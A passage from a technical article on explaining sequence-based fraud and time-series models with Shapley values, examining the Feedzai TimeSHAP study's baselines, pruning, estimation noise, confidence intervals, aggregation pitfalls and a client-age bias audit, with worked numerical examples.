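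The 0.29 also depends on how the data represents events that aren't transactions. A login has no transaction type, so that feature presumably holds some kind of blank. If so, most events in the training data have the blank, and the baseline will be close to it. Switching transaction type off would then remove both the type and most of the evidence that a transaction had taken place. A reviewer could not tell from the plot how much of the 0.29 was due to each.

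Features with negative means tended to have values that suggested legitimate use. Every account in the plot had an alarm, so other features outweighed these features.

Bento and colleagues note that the important features and events agree with what fraud analysts consider signs of account takeover. The IP address and location are examples, because a thief often connects from somewhere the client has never been. This agreement is a useful check for serious mistakes. If the plot had shown that the model relied mainly on an internal record number, something would clearly have been wrong with the model or the explanation.

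But agreement with experts is weak evidence that the numbers are accurate. An analyst who expects location to matter would probably find means of 0.05 and 0.10 equally reasonable. A stronger test would be to ask analysts to rank the features before they see the plot, and then compare their ranking with the model's.

The finding about the two constant features is better supported because it is based on an inspection of the raw data. A constant feature must have a Shapley value of zero. If a feature always equals 3, its training average is also 3, so switching it off replaces each 3 with a 3 and leaves the model's input and score unchanged.

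Anyone with access to the data can check whether a column is constant without relying on the explanation method. This check is necessary because a zero can have other causes. Finding a constant column is also useful because it may result from a fault in the data pipeline, such as a field that stopped updating.

### Client age and the bias audit

Client age had a mean attribution of 0.090, almost the same as that of event type. A reviewer who made only the event plot could easily have missed this, because age stays the same throughout a sequence.

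The positive mean doesn't show which ages raised the score. The model might give higher scores to older clients, to younger ones or to both. Plotting each client's attribution for age against their age would show which.

Bento and colleagues took the high attribution as a sign of possible discrimination, and a later bias audit found a higher false positive rate for older clients. A group's false positive rate is the share of its legitimate cases that trigger an alarm. Calculating it requires only the alarms, the true outcomes and the clients' ages, so the audit did not depend on Shapley values or the choice of baseline. It therefore supports the age finding much more strongly than a plot alone could.

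They give no figures for the audit, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was. If a fifth of the legitimate cases involved older clients, the overall rate of 0.89% could reflect rates of 2.05% for older clients and 0.60% for everyone else, which would mean more than three times as many false alarms per legitimate case. It could also reflect rates of 0.93% and 0.88%, a difference few clients would notice.

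The audit also did not establish that the age feature caused the difference. Older clients may use different devices, make different kinds of transactions or log in less often, and the model could respond to any of these, so it might still have a higher false positive rate for older clients without an age feature. A model could also give age a large attribution and have equal rates in every group, if other features offset its effect. To find out how much the age feature contributes, the bank could retrain the model without it and repeat the audit.

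Removing age from the model's inputs may not solve the problem. *The TRUST Framework* (2025), a later presentation by Feedzai, argues that eliminating protected attributes (characteristics such as age that are grounds for discrimination claims) makes matters worse because it prevents anyone from measuring the bias. This is a strong argument against deleting clients' ages from the bank's records, but a weaker one against removing age from the model's inputs, because the bank could keep the ages in a separate file for audits.

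A higher false positive rate is also only one definition of unfair treatment. Feedzai notes in the same presentation that a model cannot satisfy several fairness measures at once when the outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

For example, suppose that account takeover affects 0.2% of older clients' cases and 0.1% of younger clients' cases, and that the model has a recall of 79.9% and a false positive rate of 0.89% for both groups. By the formula given earlier, about 15% of the alarms on older clients would be correct, compared with 8% for younger clients. To make alarms equally reliable in both groups without changing recall, the bank could raise the false positive rate for older clients to about 1.8%. Legitimate older clients would then be twice as likely as legitimate younger clients to face a false alarm.

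Bento and colleagues do not report how common fraud was in each age group, so readers cannot tell whether alarms on older clients were more or less reliable than alarms on younger ones. Reliability may matter more than the false positive rate (the chance of an alarm when there is no fraud) to the investigators who have to work through the alarms. The false positive rate may matter more to an older client whose legitimate transfer the bank has blocked.

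## How much of the picture is estimation noise?

Many of the attributions behind the Feedzai plots are estimates. KernelSHAP samples combinations at random, so a second run on the same account returns somewhat different numbers. Part of the width of each plotted distribution is therefore sampling error, and the rest is real variation between accounts.

### Why event attributions are hard to estimate

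A sequence of 139 events, about the median length in the Feedzai sample, has 2^139 combinations of events, or roughly 7 × 10^41. Bento and colleagues set a limit of 32,000, which covers about one in every 2 × 10^37.

The accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on its size and on how much the values vary, and less on the fraction of the population it covers. This is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. If every event added a fixed amount to the score, KernelSHAP's linear regression would fit perfectly, and 140 suitable combinations would give exact attributions. The noise comes from interactions between events. The regression can't fit them, so they shift the coefficients differently with each new sample.

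Feature attributions have the same problem. One of the Feedzai accounts had 47 events and more than 2,000 cells, so the model has at least 43 features, which have almost nine trillion combinations. Bento and colleagues measured the noise only for event attributions, so the noise in their feature plot is unknown.

### The pruning algorithm

Pruning reduces the number of units before KernelSHAP starts. It works backwards from the event being scored.

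1. Put t = 0 in a "recent" half and all other events in an "older" half.
2. Run the model with both halves on, with only the older half on, with only the recent half on, and with both off.
3. Calculate the older half's exact Shapley value from these four scores.
4. If its absolute value is below the tolerance, stop and treat the older half as one unit from then on.
5. Otherwise, move the newest event of the older half into the recent half and return to step 2.

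With only two units, the Shapley value in step 3 is the average of two differences:

w(older) = ½ [v(older) − v(none)] + ½ [v(all) − v(recent)]

The scores for "all" and "none" are the same at every split, so each split needs only two new model runs. A sequence of 139 events needs at most 278 runs, far fewer than 32,000. Grouping i events into one divides the number of combinations by 2^(i−1). In the stolen account with 286 events, pruning left nine separate events and one group, which gives 1,024 combinations. KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them, so the 0.48 for the settings change in that account should contain no sampling error.

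### Older events that cancel out

The algorithm tests the combined value of the older half, so it can miss large effects with opposite signs. In the invented account below, each event adds or subtracts a fixed amount and the tolerance is 0.025. A new device at t = -4 raises the score by 0.30, and a login from the client's home at t = -3 lowers it by 0.30.

| Event | Effect on the score | Combined value of this event and all older ones | Algorithm |
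|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.35 | 0.48 | starts in the recent half |
| t = -1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | continues |
| t = -2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | continues |
| t = -3 | -0.30 | 0.01 | groups and stops |
| t = -4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | never gets here |
| t = -5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | never gets here |

The explanation shows one group of old events with a total attribution of 0.01. The event plot omits two of the account's three largest attributions. The signed total is correct, but the sum of the absolute values is 0.60 too low.

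The analyst can catch this case by letting the loop run to the oldest event, as Bento and colleagues did when they plotted two individual accounts, and grouping only events beyond the last split at which the value exceeds the tolerance. Here that leaves only t = -5. This could still miss some effects when events interact, because an older half can also average out to zero if it raises the score on its own and lowers it in combination with recent events.

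In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least, which may be false when a model looks for an anomaly anywhere in a series. The objection is right about efficiency, but the grouping doesn't usually hide an important old event. If the first event has a value of 0.30 and nothing offsets it, the value of the older events exceeds the tolerance at every split, so the algorithm groups nothing. The analyst then has to estimate attributions for the full sequence, with the noise that involves.

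Their own method merges neighbouring time steps into windows. They count it as an advantage that values can cancel within a window, since two adjacent values that are nearly equal and opposite probably mean little. That is reasonable for hourly heart rates, where neighbouring readings are almost interchangeable, but much less convincing for events such as a new device followed by a login.

### What pruning achieved on 1,000 sequences

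Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP ten times at each of five tolerances on 1,000 randomly chosen sequences with an alarm. They then calculated the relative standard deviation (RSD), which is the standard deviation of an attribution across runs divided by its mean. Four of the five tolerances appear here.

| Tolerance | Median length | Longest sequence | Short enough for exact values | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
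| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025 as a compromise. At that tolerance, the typical error was still about as large as the attribution itself.

The relative standard deviation (RSD) is an awkward measure here because it can be large when the error is harmless. An event with an attribution of 0.001 and an error of 0.002, for example, has an RSD of 2. Pruning merges many such events into one unit, which would lower the average RSD even if the estimates for the remaining events did not improve. The standard deviation at each position, in the units of the score, would be more useful to a reviewer.

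The remaining noise also varies between sequences. Sequences short enough for exact values should have none. If the RSD is an average over sequences and the exact ones count as zero, the other 41.7% average about 2.35 at a tolerance of 0.025. The same calculation without pruning gives 1.90 for the sequences that need estimation. Accounts with long, complicated histories probably produce most of the noise in the event plot, and pruning helps them least.

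Reducing the noise this way leaves the reviewer with less detail about old events. A tolerance of 0.05 would give steadier numbers, but it could hide a group of events with a larger attribution than some of the recent positions, whose means in the Feedzai plot were as low as 0.03.

### What averaging cures

Suppose that the true attributions at one position have a standard deviation of 0.05 across sequences, and that estimation adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.08. The plotted attributions then have a standard deviation of

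√(0.05² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.094

and the standard error of their mean over 1,000 independent sequences is

0.094 / √1,000 ≈ 0.003

The mean is precise enough for almost any purpose, but 72% of the variance in the density plot is estimation noise. A tail of high values at t = -12 could therefore consist mainly of bad estimates.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in nine combinations of dataset and forecasting model. Their estimates for individual cells were still improving at the largest sampling budget they compared with their reference. But in eight of the nine combinations, the average lag, weighted by attribution size, was within a quarter of a time step of the reference even at the smallest budget.

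Averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction in every sequence, such as those from pruning. Pruning involves no random sampling, so it hides the same events in every run, and adding runs or sequences will not recover them.

Averaging absolute values also keeps estimation noise in the summary, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If a feature has no effect and its estimation error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, its mean absolute attribution is about 0.064, however many sequences the analyst explains. A standard deviation of only 0.0125 would be enough to bring such a feature to the 0.01 cut-off that Bento and colleagues used for their feature plot.

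Sequences can also share errors if the software uses the same random seed for each one. Two sequences with the same number of units then get the same sampled combinations, and if the model responds similarly to both, the errors will be similar too. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors, the standard error in the example rises from 0.003 to about 0.025. Using a new seed for every sequence prevents this.

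The analyst can measure the noise by running every explanation twice with different seeds. Half the mean squared difference between the two runs estimates the error variance, which is 0.0064 in the example. Subtracting this from the plotted variance of 0.0089 leaves 0.0025, the square of the true spread, 0.05. Averaging the product of each sequence's two estimates gives the mean squared attribution without the upward bias, because the two errors are independent. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, uses a related correction for a measure of how much each feature reduces a model's loss, and reports that the resulting intervals reach their nominal coverage.

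### Putting intervals on the means

Bento and colleagues report their means without intervals. An analyst can add intervals with a bootstrap, which needs no further model runs. From a table of 1,000 sequences, the analyst draws 1,000 at random with replacement and recalculates the mean at every position. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the means at each position form its interval. The interval reflects both the real variation between sequences and any independent estimation error.

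Drawing single sequences is wrong when several come from the same customer or patient. Ten sequences from one customer share an age, a home and a set of devices, so they carry less information than sequences from ten customers. The analyst should draw whole customers instead and include all of a customer's sequences each time that customer comes up. The difference can be large. If 1,000 sequences come from 100 customers with ten each, and attributions within a customer have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of

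1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

and the standard error grows from 0.003 to 0.007.

Medical data can be far more concentrated in a few people. One dataset that Nayebi and colleagues used has 5,816 sequences from only 25 patients. To compare explanation methods, they explained 50 random test sequences from it and drew error bars of one standard error. If they treated the 50 sequences as independent, the bars are probably too short.

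Intervals on mean absolute attributions need more care, because a bootstrap around a biased average shows only how stable that biased average is. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) derives intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. The absolute value is harder to handle because standard theory fails at its kink at zero, so the method replaces it with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the sample grows. The method assumes independent observations. Its intervals also describe how features relate to the real outcome, using the fitted model as an imperfect estimate of that relationship, whereas a reviewer usually wants to know how the model itself behaves, including its faults.

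An interval accounts only for what the analyst allowed to vary. *φ-Table* (2025) lists the random perturbations, the background data, the fitted model and the choice of explained cases among the possible sources of variation. The bootstrap above keeps the model and the baseline fixed. That suits a review of one model in production, but a bank that retrains every month may want to know whether next month's plot will look the same. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) treats these two cases separately. For retrained models, it bases its intervals on a t-distribution over the separate fits. With five fits, a 95% interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

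Repeating every explanation takes a lot of computation. An analyst can instead estimate the error from a single run by resampling its feature combinations and refitting KernelSHAP's regression to each resample, without running the model again. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, compared such estimates with 300 real repetitions on life-expectancy data. With 16 features and 402 of the 65,536 combinations, the bootstrap built into the R package shapr gave standard deviations that were too small for most features, while a new version by Aanes came close to those from the real repetitions. With five features, shapr's were sometimes slightly too large and the new version's slightly too small. Both studies were small and used a linear model, so it would be sensible to check any such shortcut against real repetitions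 on a few dozen sequences.

### Better estimators

Much recent work tries to get more accuracy from the same number of model runs, in some cases by choosing the combinations differently. Under standard KernelSHAP sampling, about 18% of the draws for 139 events have exactly one event on or exactly one off. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends leverage-score sampling, which for ordinary KernelSHAP makes every number of active events equally likely and reduces that share to 1.4%. The number of combinations that its accuracy guarantee requires grows only slightly faster than the number of units. *Adalina* (2026) derives an optimal distribution for its own family of estimators, under which the share is about 6%. *PolySHAP* also adds interaction terms to the regression, which directly addresses the source of the noise.

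Another approach is to draw combinations in opposite pairs, so that each run with one set of events on is followed by a run with only the other events on. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that this improves KernelSHAP and show that its errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. *Adalina* gives an exact condition for when pairing helps in its own framework, which implies that pairing sometimes doesn't help there.

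TempShap, by Zhao and colleagues, applies pairing to whole orders. It starts with every cell off, switches the cells on one at a time in a random order, and records each change in the model's squared error. It then does the same in reverse order and averages the two changes for each cell. The estimates are correct on average for any number of pairs and always add up to the right total.

Pairing each order with its reverse removes all noise from interactions between two cells. If cell a comes before cell b in one order, it comes after b in the other, so on average each gets half of their joint effect. Only interactions among three or more cells still cause errors, and pairing can reduce these too. In a model that returns 1 only when three cells are all on, as in the first section, a cell gets 1 if it is turned on last and 0 otherwise. Averaging two independent orders gives a variance of 1/9.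 Averaging an order and its reverse gives the cell 1/2 if it is first or last and 0 if it is in the middle, which lowers the variance to 1/18.

Zhao and colleagues compared paired orders with the same number of independent orders on weather, oil-temperature and exchange-rate data. The errors below are relative to a reference based on 128 pairs. A Transformer is a neural network that uses attention instead of recurrence.

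| Data and model | 1 pair | 2 independent orders | 32 pairs | 64 independent orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, LSTM | 0.224 | 0.601 | 0.042 | 0.107 |
| Oil temperature, LSTM | 0.064 | 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Exchange rates, LSTM | 0.238 | 0.600 | 0.049 | 0.096 |
| Exchange rates, Transformer | 1.753 | 1.642 | 0.364 | 0.397 |

Pairing cut the error by about half or more for all three recurrent models. It made little difference for the exchange-rate Transformer, and with a single pair the error was slightly larger.

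The same procedure would work for event attributions of a fraud score. One order of 139 events takes 140 model runs, so a budget of 32,000 runs allows about 114 pairs of orders without grouping old events. The estimates would still contain some noise if the fraud model reacts to combinations of three or four events, but the analyst could measure that noise from the differences between pairs.

Other methods save time by explaining fewer, larger units. Nayebi and colleagues cut computing time by 80% by merging ten neighbouring time points. Kim and Park report that their method, which groups related features, was on average 3.38 times faster than TimeSHAP in power-system forecasting. Zhao and colleagues found the same method the slowest of six in a test on synthetic data, where it took 64.2 seconds and their paired estimator took 0.5. The grouping method needed far fewer model runs, but finding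 the groups took most of the time. Grouping is therefore more likely to be worthwhile with a slow model, provided that the reviewer does not need attributions for single events.

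## What does combining sequences hide?

Averaging over many sequences removes much of the estimation noise, but it also removes real differences between sequences, so two models that work quite differently can produce the same pair of plots. An analyst can often recover the difference by splitting the sequences into groups, lining them up differently or running the model a few more times.

### Opposite effects cancel

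Suppose a location feature adds 0.2 to the score in 50 accounts and subtracts 0.2 in another 50. Its signed mean is 0, the same as for a feature the model never uses. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.2, the same as for a feature that adds 0.2 in every account. Reporting both averages distinguishes these three features.

Cancellation is harder to notice when one group is small. If a feature adds 0.01 to the score in 950 accounts and subtracts 0.19 in the other 50, the signed mean is again 0, and the mean absolute attribution is only 0.019. A reader would probably think the feature is minor, although it lowers the score considerably for one account in twenty.

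A density plot shows two groups, but not which accounts belong to each. To find out, the analyst can colour the points or split the accounts by an input value. A useful split leaves little variation within each group. Here are two ways to split the 100 accounts in the first example.

| Group | Accounts | Mean attribution | Variance within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 0 | 0.04 |
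| Older clients | 40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Younger clients | 60 | 0 | 0.04 |
| New device | 50 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Known device | 50 | -0.2 | 0 |

Splitting by age does not explain the variation, because each age group contains equal numbers of positive and negative attributions. Splitting by device explains all of it. In the model, location seems to count as evidence of suspicious activity on a new device and as evidence against it on a known one.

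### Regional explanations in tabular models

Researchers who work on tabular models call this kind of loss "aggregation bias". *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) illustrates it with a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and days off, and the average curve hides the difference. *REPID* (2022) attributes the problem to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and warns that the resulting global explanations are usually wrong for many individuals.

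The usual remedy is a regional explanation, which covers a group of similar cases. *VINE* (2019), an early paper on the idea, treats such groups as exceptions to the model's general behaviour. It points out that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading local explanations of 10 random cases out of 100,000. *Effector* (2024) describes a Python package that automates the search for groups. The package scores how much variation each average curve hides and uses the score to decide whether to split a feature and which splits to keep.

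The same search works on a table of sequence attributions, with some changes. In a tabular effect plot, the horizontal axis shows the feature's value, so any spread at one value must come from other features. The feature-wise summary has no such axis, so a wide distribution for client age could mean that the model scores older and younger clients differently, or that it treats clients of the same age differently depending on their history. Plotting each attribution against the client's age distinguishes these two cases.

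Sequences can also be split in many more ways than a table, which can be split by its columns. An analyst can split account histories by length, number of devices, time since the last settings change or anything else that can be computed from them. If an analyst tests 200 irrelevant splits at the 1% level, about two will pass by chance. It is safer to search for splits in half of the sequences and check them in the other half.

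Estimation noise limits how much variance any split can explain. In the previous section's example, 0.0064 of the total variance of 0.0089 was noise. Even a perfect split would leave that 0.0064, so the analyst should subtract it before deciding that a group is still mixed.

Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) proposes restricting the reference data to each region, though it also allows a fixed baseline from outside the region. If a model adds 0.005 to the score for every year of age, a client of 74 gets an attribution of 0.15 for age against the overall average of 44, but only 0.02 against the average of 70 among older clients. The regional baseline helps show what distinguishes one older client from another, but a bias reviewer who used it would miss most of the effect of age.

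*Regional Explanations* (2026) groups cases with similar feature importances into regions, on the assumption that within each region the model is roughly a sum of separate feature effects. It describes choosing the regions as a key challenge and suggests also using interactions to group cases. This would be even more important for recurrent models, whose scores often depend on combinations of events.

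### The same position can hold different events

Two accounts examined by Bento and colleagues show how averaging by position can combine different kinds of event. In sequence B, the stolen account, the event at t = -4 was a settings change with an attribution of 0.48. In sequence A, an account with a score of 0.57, the event at t = -4 was an earlier transaction with an attribution of 0.17. The mean attribution, 0.325, does not reliably describe either settings changes or earlier transactions.

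The analyst could instead align events by type or by elapsed time. In the three invented accounts below, a settings change comes before a transfer at t = 0, and all other earlier events have zero attribution.

| Account | Position of the settings change | Time before the transfer | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = -2 | 6 minutes | 0.40 |
| 2 | t = -3 | 40 minutes | 0.40 |
| 3 | t = -4 | 3 days | 0.10 |

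The means by position are 0.13 at t = -2, 0.13 at t = -3 and 0.03 at t = -4. Each account has only one effect, which always comes from a settings change, but the plot would show three fairly small effects at different positions.

The mean by event type is 0.30 for settings changes and zero for logins. These means identify the right kind of event but hide the much weaker effect of the older change.

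When grouped by elapsed time, events from the last hour contribute 0.27 per account and all older events contribute 0.03. A reviewer can tell from these totals that recent history matters, but not which recent events matter.

Combining event type and time gives the clearest result, with 0.40 for a settings change in the last hour and 0.10 for an older one. However, the table then has many more columns, with fewer sequences in each.

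Medical researchers often work with elapsed time, since a patient may have ten tests in one day and none for the next year. The model in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) receives the relative date of each event instead of its place in the sequence. *ExBEHRT* (2023) adds up the sizes of one patient's attributions by feature and time slot. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) suggests two other scales, the patient's age and the calendar date. In a bank, aligning events by calendar date could reveal that many accounts had odd attributions on the day the login system changed.

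The best choice depends partly on the model's inputs. If they include the order of events but not their times, two accounts with the same events in the same order get the same score, however quickly the events followed one another. Any difference between the time columns then reflects which accounts fall into each column.

When events are aligned by type, the total for each type can hide how much a single event contributes. Suppose an account has 200 logins at 0.001 each and one settings change at 0.20. Both types total 0.20, but the settings change has 200 times the effect of each login. The analyst should say whether a bar shows the total per account or the mean per event.

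Pruning also hides differences between event types, such as logins and transactions, because it gives a group of old events a single attribution. One solution is to group the old events by type before running KernelSHAP, so that all old logins switch on and off together and all old transactions do the same.

### Combinations and their order

Suppose three models score an account with a settings change followed by a transfer, each with a base score of 0. The first adds 0.4 for each event. The second returns 0.8 if both events are present, in any order. The third returns 0.8 only if the settings change comes before the transfer. All three models give the account a score of 0.8 and each event a Shapley value of 0.4, so an event-wise summary would show the same two moderate bars for each model.

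Four scores are enough to detect the combination. With the rest of the account left as it is, the analyst calculates

v(both) − v(settings change only) − v(transfer only) + v(neither)

The interaction is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0 for the additive model and 0.8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.8 for the other two. Averaging it over all accounts that contain both events gives a summary that needs at most four model runs per account.

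To detect the role of order, the analyst has to change the order. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) moves each input to every position, shuffles the others, and calculates the input's Shapley value there. The average of these Shapley values across positions measures the effect of the input's own value. The slope of a line fitted through them measures the effect of moving the input later in the sequence.

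| Model | Shapley value of each event | Interaction | Average over positions | Slope for the settings change | Slope for the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4 for each event | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both, in any order | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs the settings change first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | -0.4 | 0.4 |

Only the order-sensitive model has non-zero slopes. As each event moves later in the sequence, the settings change's contribution falls from 0.4 to 0 and the transfer's rises from 0 to 0.4.

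Ordinary Shapley values can all be zero when only order matters. In an example game from Hill and colleagues, a player draws hats, gloves and a bag, and hats count only if they come after the bag. A player who draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves scores nothing, and every item has a Shapley value of zero. Reordering the items shows that the hats and the bag could have contributed to the score.

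This method gives local results, but an analyst could average the values and slopes by event type. The main difficulty is that some reordered histories make no sense, such as one where a transfer comes before the login that made it possible. Hill and colleagues describe an extension for parts of a sequence that must stay in a fixed order.

Sood and Craven test whether the order of a feature's values matters across a whole dataset. Their method finds the stretch of time in which a feature matters most, shuffles the feature's values within that stretch, and checks whether the model's errors increase significantly. In a model that predicts deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive care, they found that 31 of 76 features mattered, and that the order of values mattered for some of those. They suggest the model had picked up trends. The test assumes regular measurements and sequences of equal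 length, so it would suit hourly heart rates better than bank account histories. It also shuffles one feature at a time, leaving the others in place, rather than moving whole events.

A summary can also preserve the order of events by counting ordered pairs. *TEE4EHR* (2024) does this for a model with attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier event when it processes a later one. For every ordered pair of event types, it records how often the pair occurs and in what share of those cases the attention exceeds a threshold. A settings change followed by a transfer would have a separate entry from the reverse order. But as Bento and colleagues note, researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's behaviour.

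In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) argue that attributions for single events are too fragmented to show how a business process unfolds, while explanations of a whole history lose too much detail. Their method cuts each history into segments of neighbouring events and calculates a Shapley value for each segment. If T is the share of cases in which one activity directly follows another, keeping that pair in the same segment adds a penalty of −log T, and every cut adds a fixed penalty β. Because the penalties are summed, the total is smallest when the method cuts wherever −log T is greater than β.

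With natural logarithms and a β of 2, the method cuts at any transition with a probability below 13.5%. If each event in the Feedzai data were independent of the one before, 70% of transitions would lead to a login, 20% to a transaction and 10% to a settings change. The method would then start a new segment at every settings change and nowhere else. The last five events of sequence B (a settings change, a login and three transactions) would form one segment, which is close to how a fraud analyst would describe the theft. The segment's attribution would not show which of the five events mattered. To summarise many accounts, the analyst would also need a rule for matching segments, such as grouping those that start with the same type of event.

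### Why cell attributions are hard to average

Cell attributions show how much each feature contributes at each event, which the separate event and feature plots cannot show. In sequence A, the amount at t = 0 alone accounts for 0.21 of the score of 0.57. Bento and colleagues found in the raw data that this transfer was unusually large.

The largest attribution in sequence B, 0.274, appears to be for the transaction type at t = -4. That event was a settings change, so this attribution probably comes from the blank that stands in for a missing transaction type. A reviewer who saw only the feature plot, where transaction type has the largest bar, would naturally assume that the model was reacting to kinds of transaction.

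However, cells do not show when a prediction depends on a combination. If the prediction depends on both the settings change and the transfer, the credit is split between their cells, just as it is between the events.

Cell attributions are hard to average because TimeSHAP isolates different cells in different accounts. The amount at t = 0 might be a separate unit in one account and part of "other features of this event" in the next. Suppose its true attribution is 0.30 in 2 accounts out of 10 and 0.05 in the other 8, and TimeSHAP isolates it only in the first 2. The true mean is 0.10. Averaging over only the accounts where the cell appears gives 0.30, and counting it as zero in the others gives 0.06.

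An analyst who wants averages should define the same units for every account in advance. The units might include the amount of the current transaction, its location, all settings changes in the last day and all older events. With only ten units, the Shapley values can be computed exactly. The units have to cover the whole matrix without overlapping, and the analyst has to guess which distinctions will matter.

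### Correct alarms, false alarms and missed fraud

Choosing which sequences to combine can hide as much as averaging them. Bento and colleagues' plots cover only alarms, so they leave out the fraud cases the model missed, roughly one in five.

They also mix correct alarms with false ones. The hypothetical mean values below show how this can affect a summary when only 8% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example where one case in a thousand is fraudulent.

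| Feature | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Client age | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A new device contributes most to catching thieves, and client age contributes mainly to false alarms. The combined plot hides this difference and makes age look twice as important as a new device.

A random sample of 1,000 alarms would contain only about 80 correct ones, which is few for a density plot. The analyst can instead draw 500 correct and 500 false alarms, then weight their means by 8% and 92% to get the mean for all alarms.

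A missed fraud raises no alarm, so the analyst needs to choose another score to explain. The obvious choice is the score of the transfer that the client later reported. The negative attributions are likely to be the most informative. For example, a settings change might add 0.40 and a large transfer 0.20, while a familiar location subtracts 0.35 and keeps the account below the threshold. The location might be familiar because the thief used the victim's own computer. The missed frauds available for review include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

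Sahatova and colleagues describe earlier work that took this approach with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. The researchers collected event attributions for false positives and false negatives, then searched them for rules that identified where in the data the errors arose.

### Merging patterns instead of positions

Three papers from 2026 avoid averaging by position. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the shapes that a model responds to in each class of time series. It starts with local explanations that score the importance of rises, falls, peaks and troughs. It then merges similar shapes from different series and selects series one at a time so that together they cover the most important shapes. The summary describes each shape by the mean and standard deviation of its timing and of its length or height.

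On a dataset of light spectra from coffee beans, this gave more detail than averaging by position would have. Two different networks relied on the region between steps 210 and 240. The important shapes were high peaks for Robusta beans and lower peaks together with troughs for Arabica.

Mekonnen and colleagues tested two networks on six public datasets, with 15 or 30 series per class. They report a "global faithfulness" between about 0.50 and 0.83 that hardly changed as they merged more shapes. This is the average R² of the local explanations for the selected series, where R² measures how well each explanation reproduces the model's output near its own series. Merging can change which series the method selects but not the R² of any explanation, so the average would stay high even if the merged summary were misleading.

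Merging shapes can also bring back the original problem. If one group contains peaks at steps 20 and 80, the summary gives their position as 50 ± 30, even though there may be no peak at step 50. The importance of a shape is based on absolute values, so a reader can't see whether it raised or lowered the score. The method handles only one variable at a time, and the researchers have yet to test it with human readers. To apply the method to bank accounts, someone would first have to replace rises and peaks with patterns of events.

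### Showing examples instead of averages

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) argue in *INSIGHTS* that averaging attributions over a dataset can blur effects that depend on the event and its context. They show the reader a small set of examples instead. Their method scores every stretch of a series for steep trends, values outside the normal range and sudden changes. It then picks high-scoring stretches that differ as much as possible from those already chosen.

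On artificial data with four types of event, six examples chosen this way included all four types. ProtoDash, an existing method for choosing representative examples, found three, and random choice found one. Three intensive-care clinicians then looked at examples from a model that predicts heart rate. One correctly observed that the model relied heavily on the last three measurements.

In a larger study, 103 participants saw six examples of a simple stock-price model and then tried to recognise its predictions among three options. Those who saw examples from the new method were right 77% of the time, against 68% for those who saw examples from ProtoDash (p = 0.08), a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups saw examples, so the study does not show whether examples work better than averages.

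A reviewer cannot tell from six examples how common a behaviour is. The default scoring rules also use only the data, not the model's predictions, so they could miss a serious error in an uneventful stretch. A reviewer of a fraud model could use a density plot to see how many accounts have a large attribution at t = -4, and read a few complete accounts to see what happened in them.

### Letting the context decide

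*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the same short pattern can mean different things in different series. For example, a spike in heart rate is normal during exercise but may be a warning at rest. The method trains a separate network that learns a set of short patterns and a description of the whole series, which determines how much weight each pattern gets in that series. Stretches with enough weight become the units of a Shapley calculation, which uses only the original model's scores.

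The new method was tested on artificial series whose important time steps were known. The main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 when an explanation ranks all the important steps first. On one dataset where identical patterns occur in different contexts, the new method scored 0.933 and the best of eight alternatives scored 0.641. On real heart recordings the gap was much smaller, 0.741 against 0.723, and the same alternative did better on two other measures.

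When Zhang and colleagues gave each pattern a single weight for the whole dataset, the average result on the artificial data fell from 0.888 to 0.637. That version also lacked the network's description of the whole series, so the weights may not account for the whole drop. The result still suggests that a fixed ranking of patterns, such as one produced by averaging, can be a poor guide to individual series when context matters, although they designed some of the tests around this situation.

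The method explains one series at a time and provides no summary of the model. Its output is also unsuitable for averaging because the method drops the signs of the Shapley values and rescales each series so that its largest value is about 1. In an average, an account whose most important event added 0.02 to the score would count as much as one whose most important event added 0.48. To combine the results, an analyst would have to group the original Shapley values by pattern and context.

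## Does a low value mean the model ignores an input, and a high one that it relies on it?

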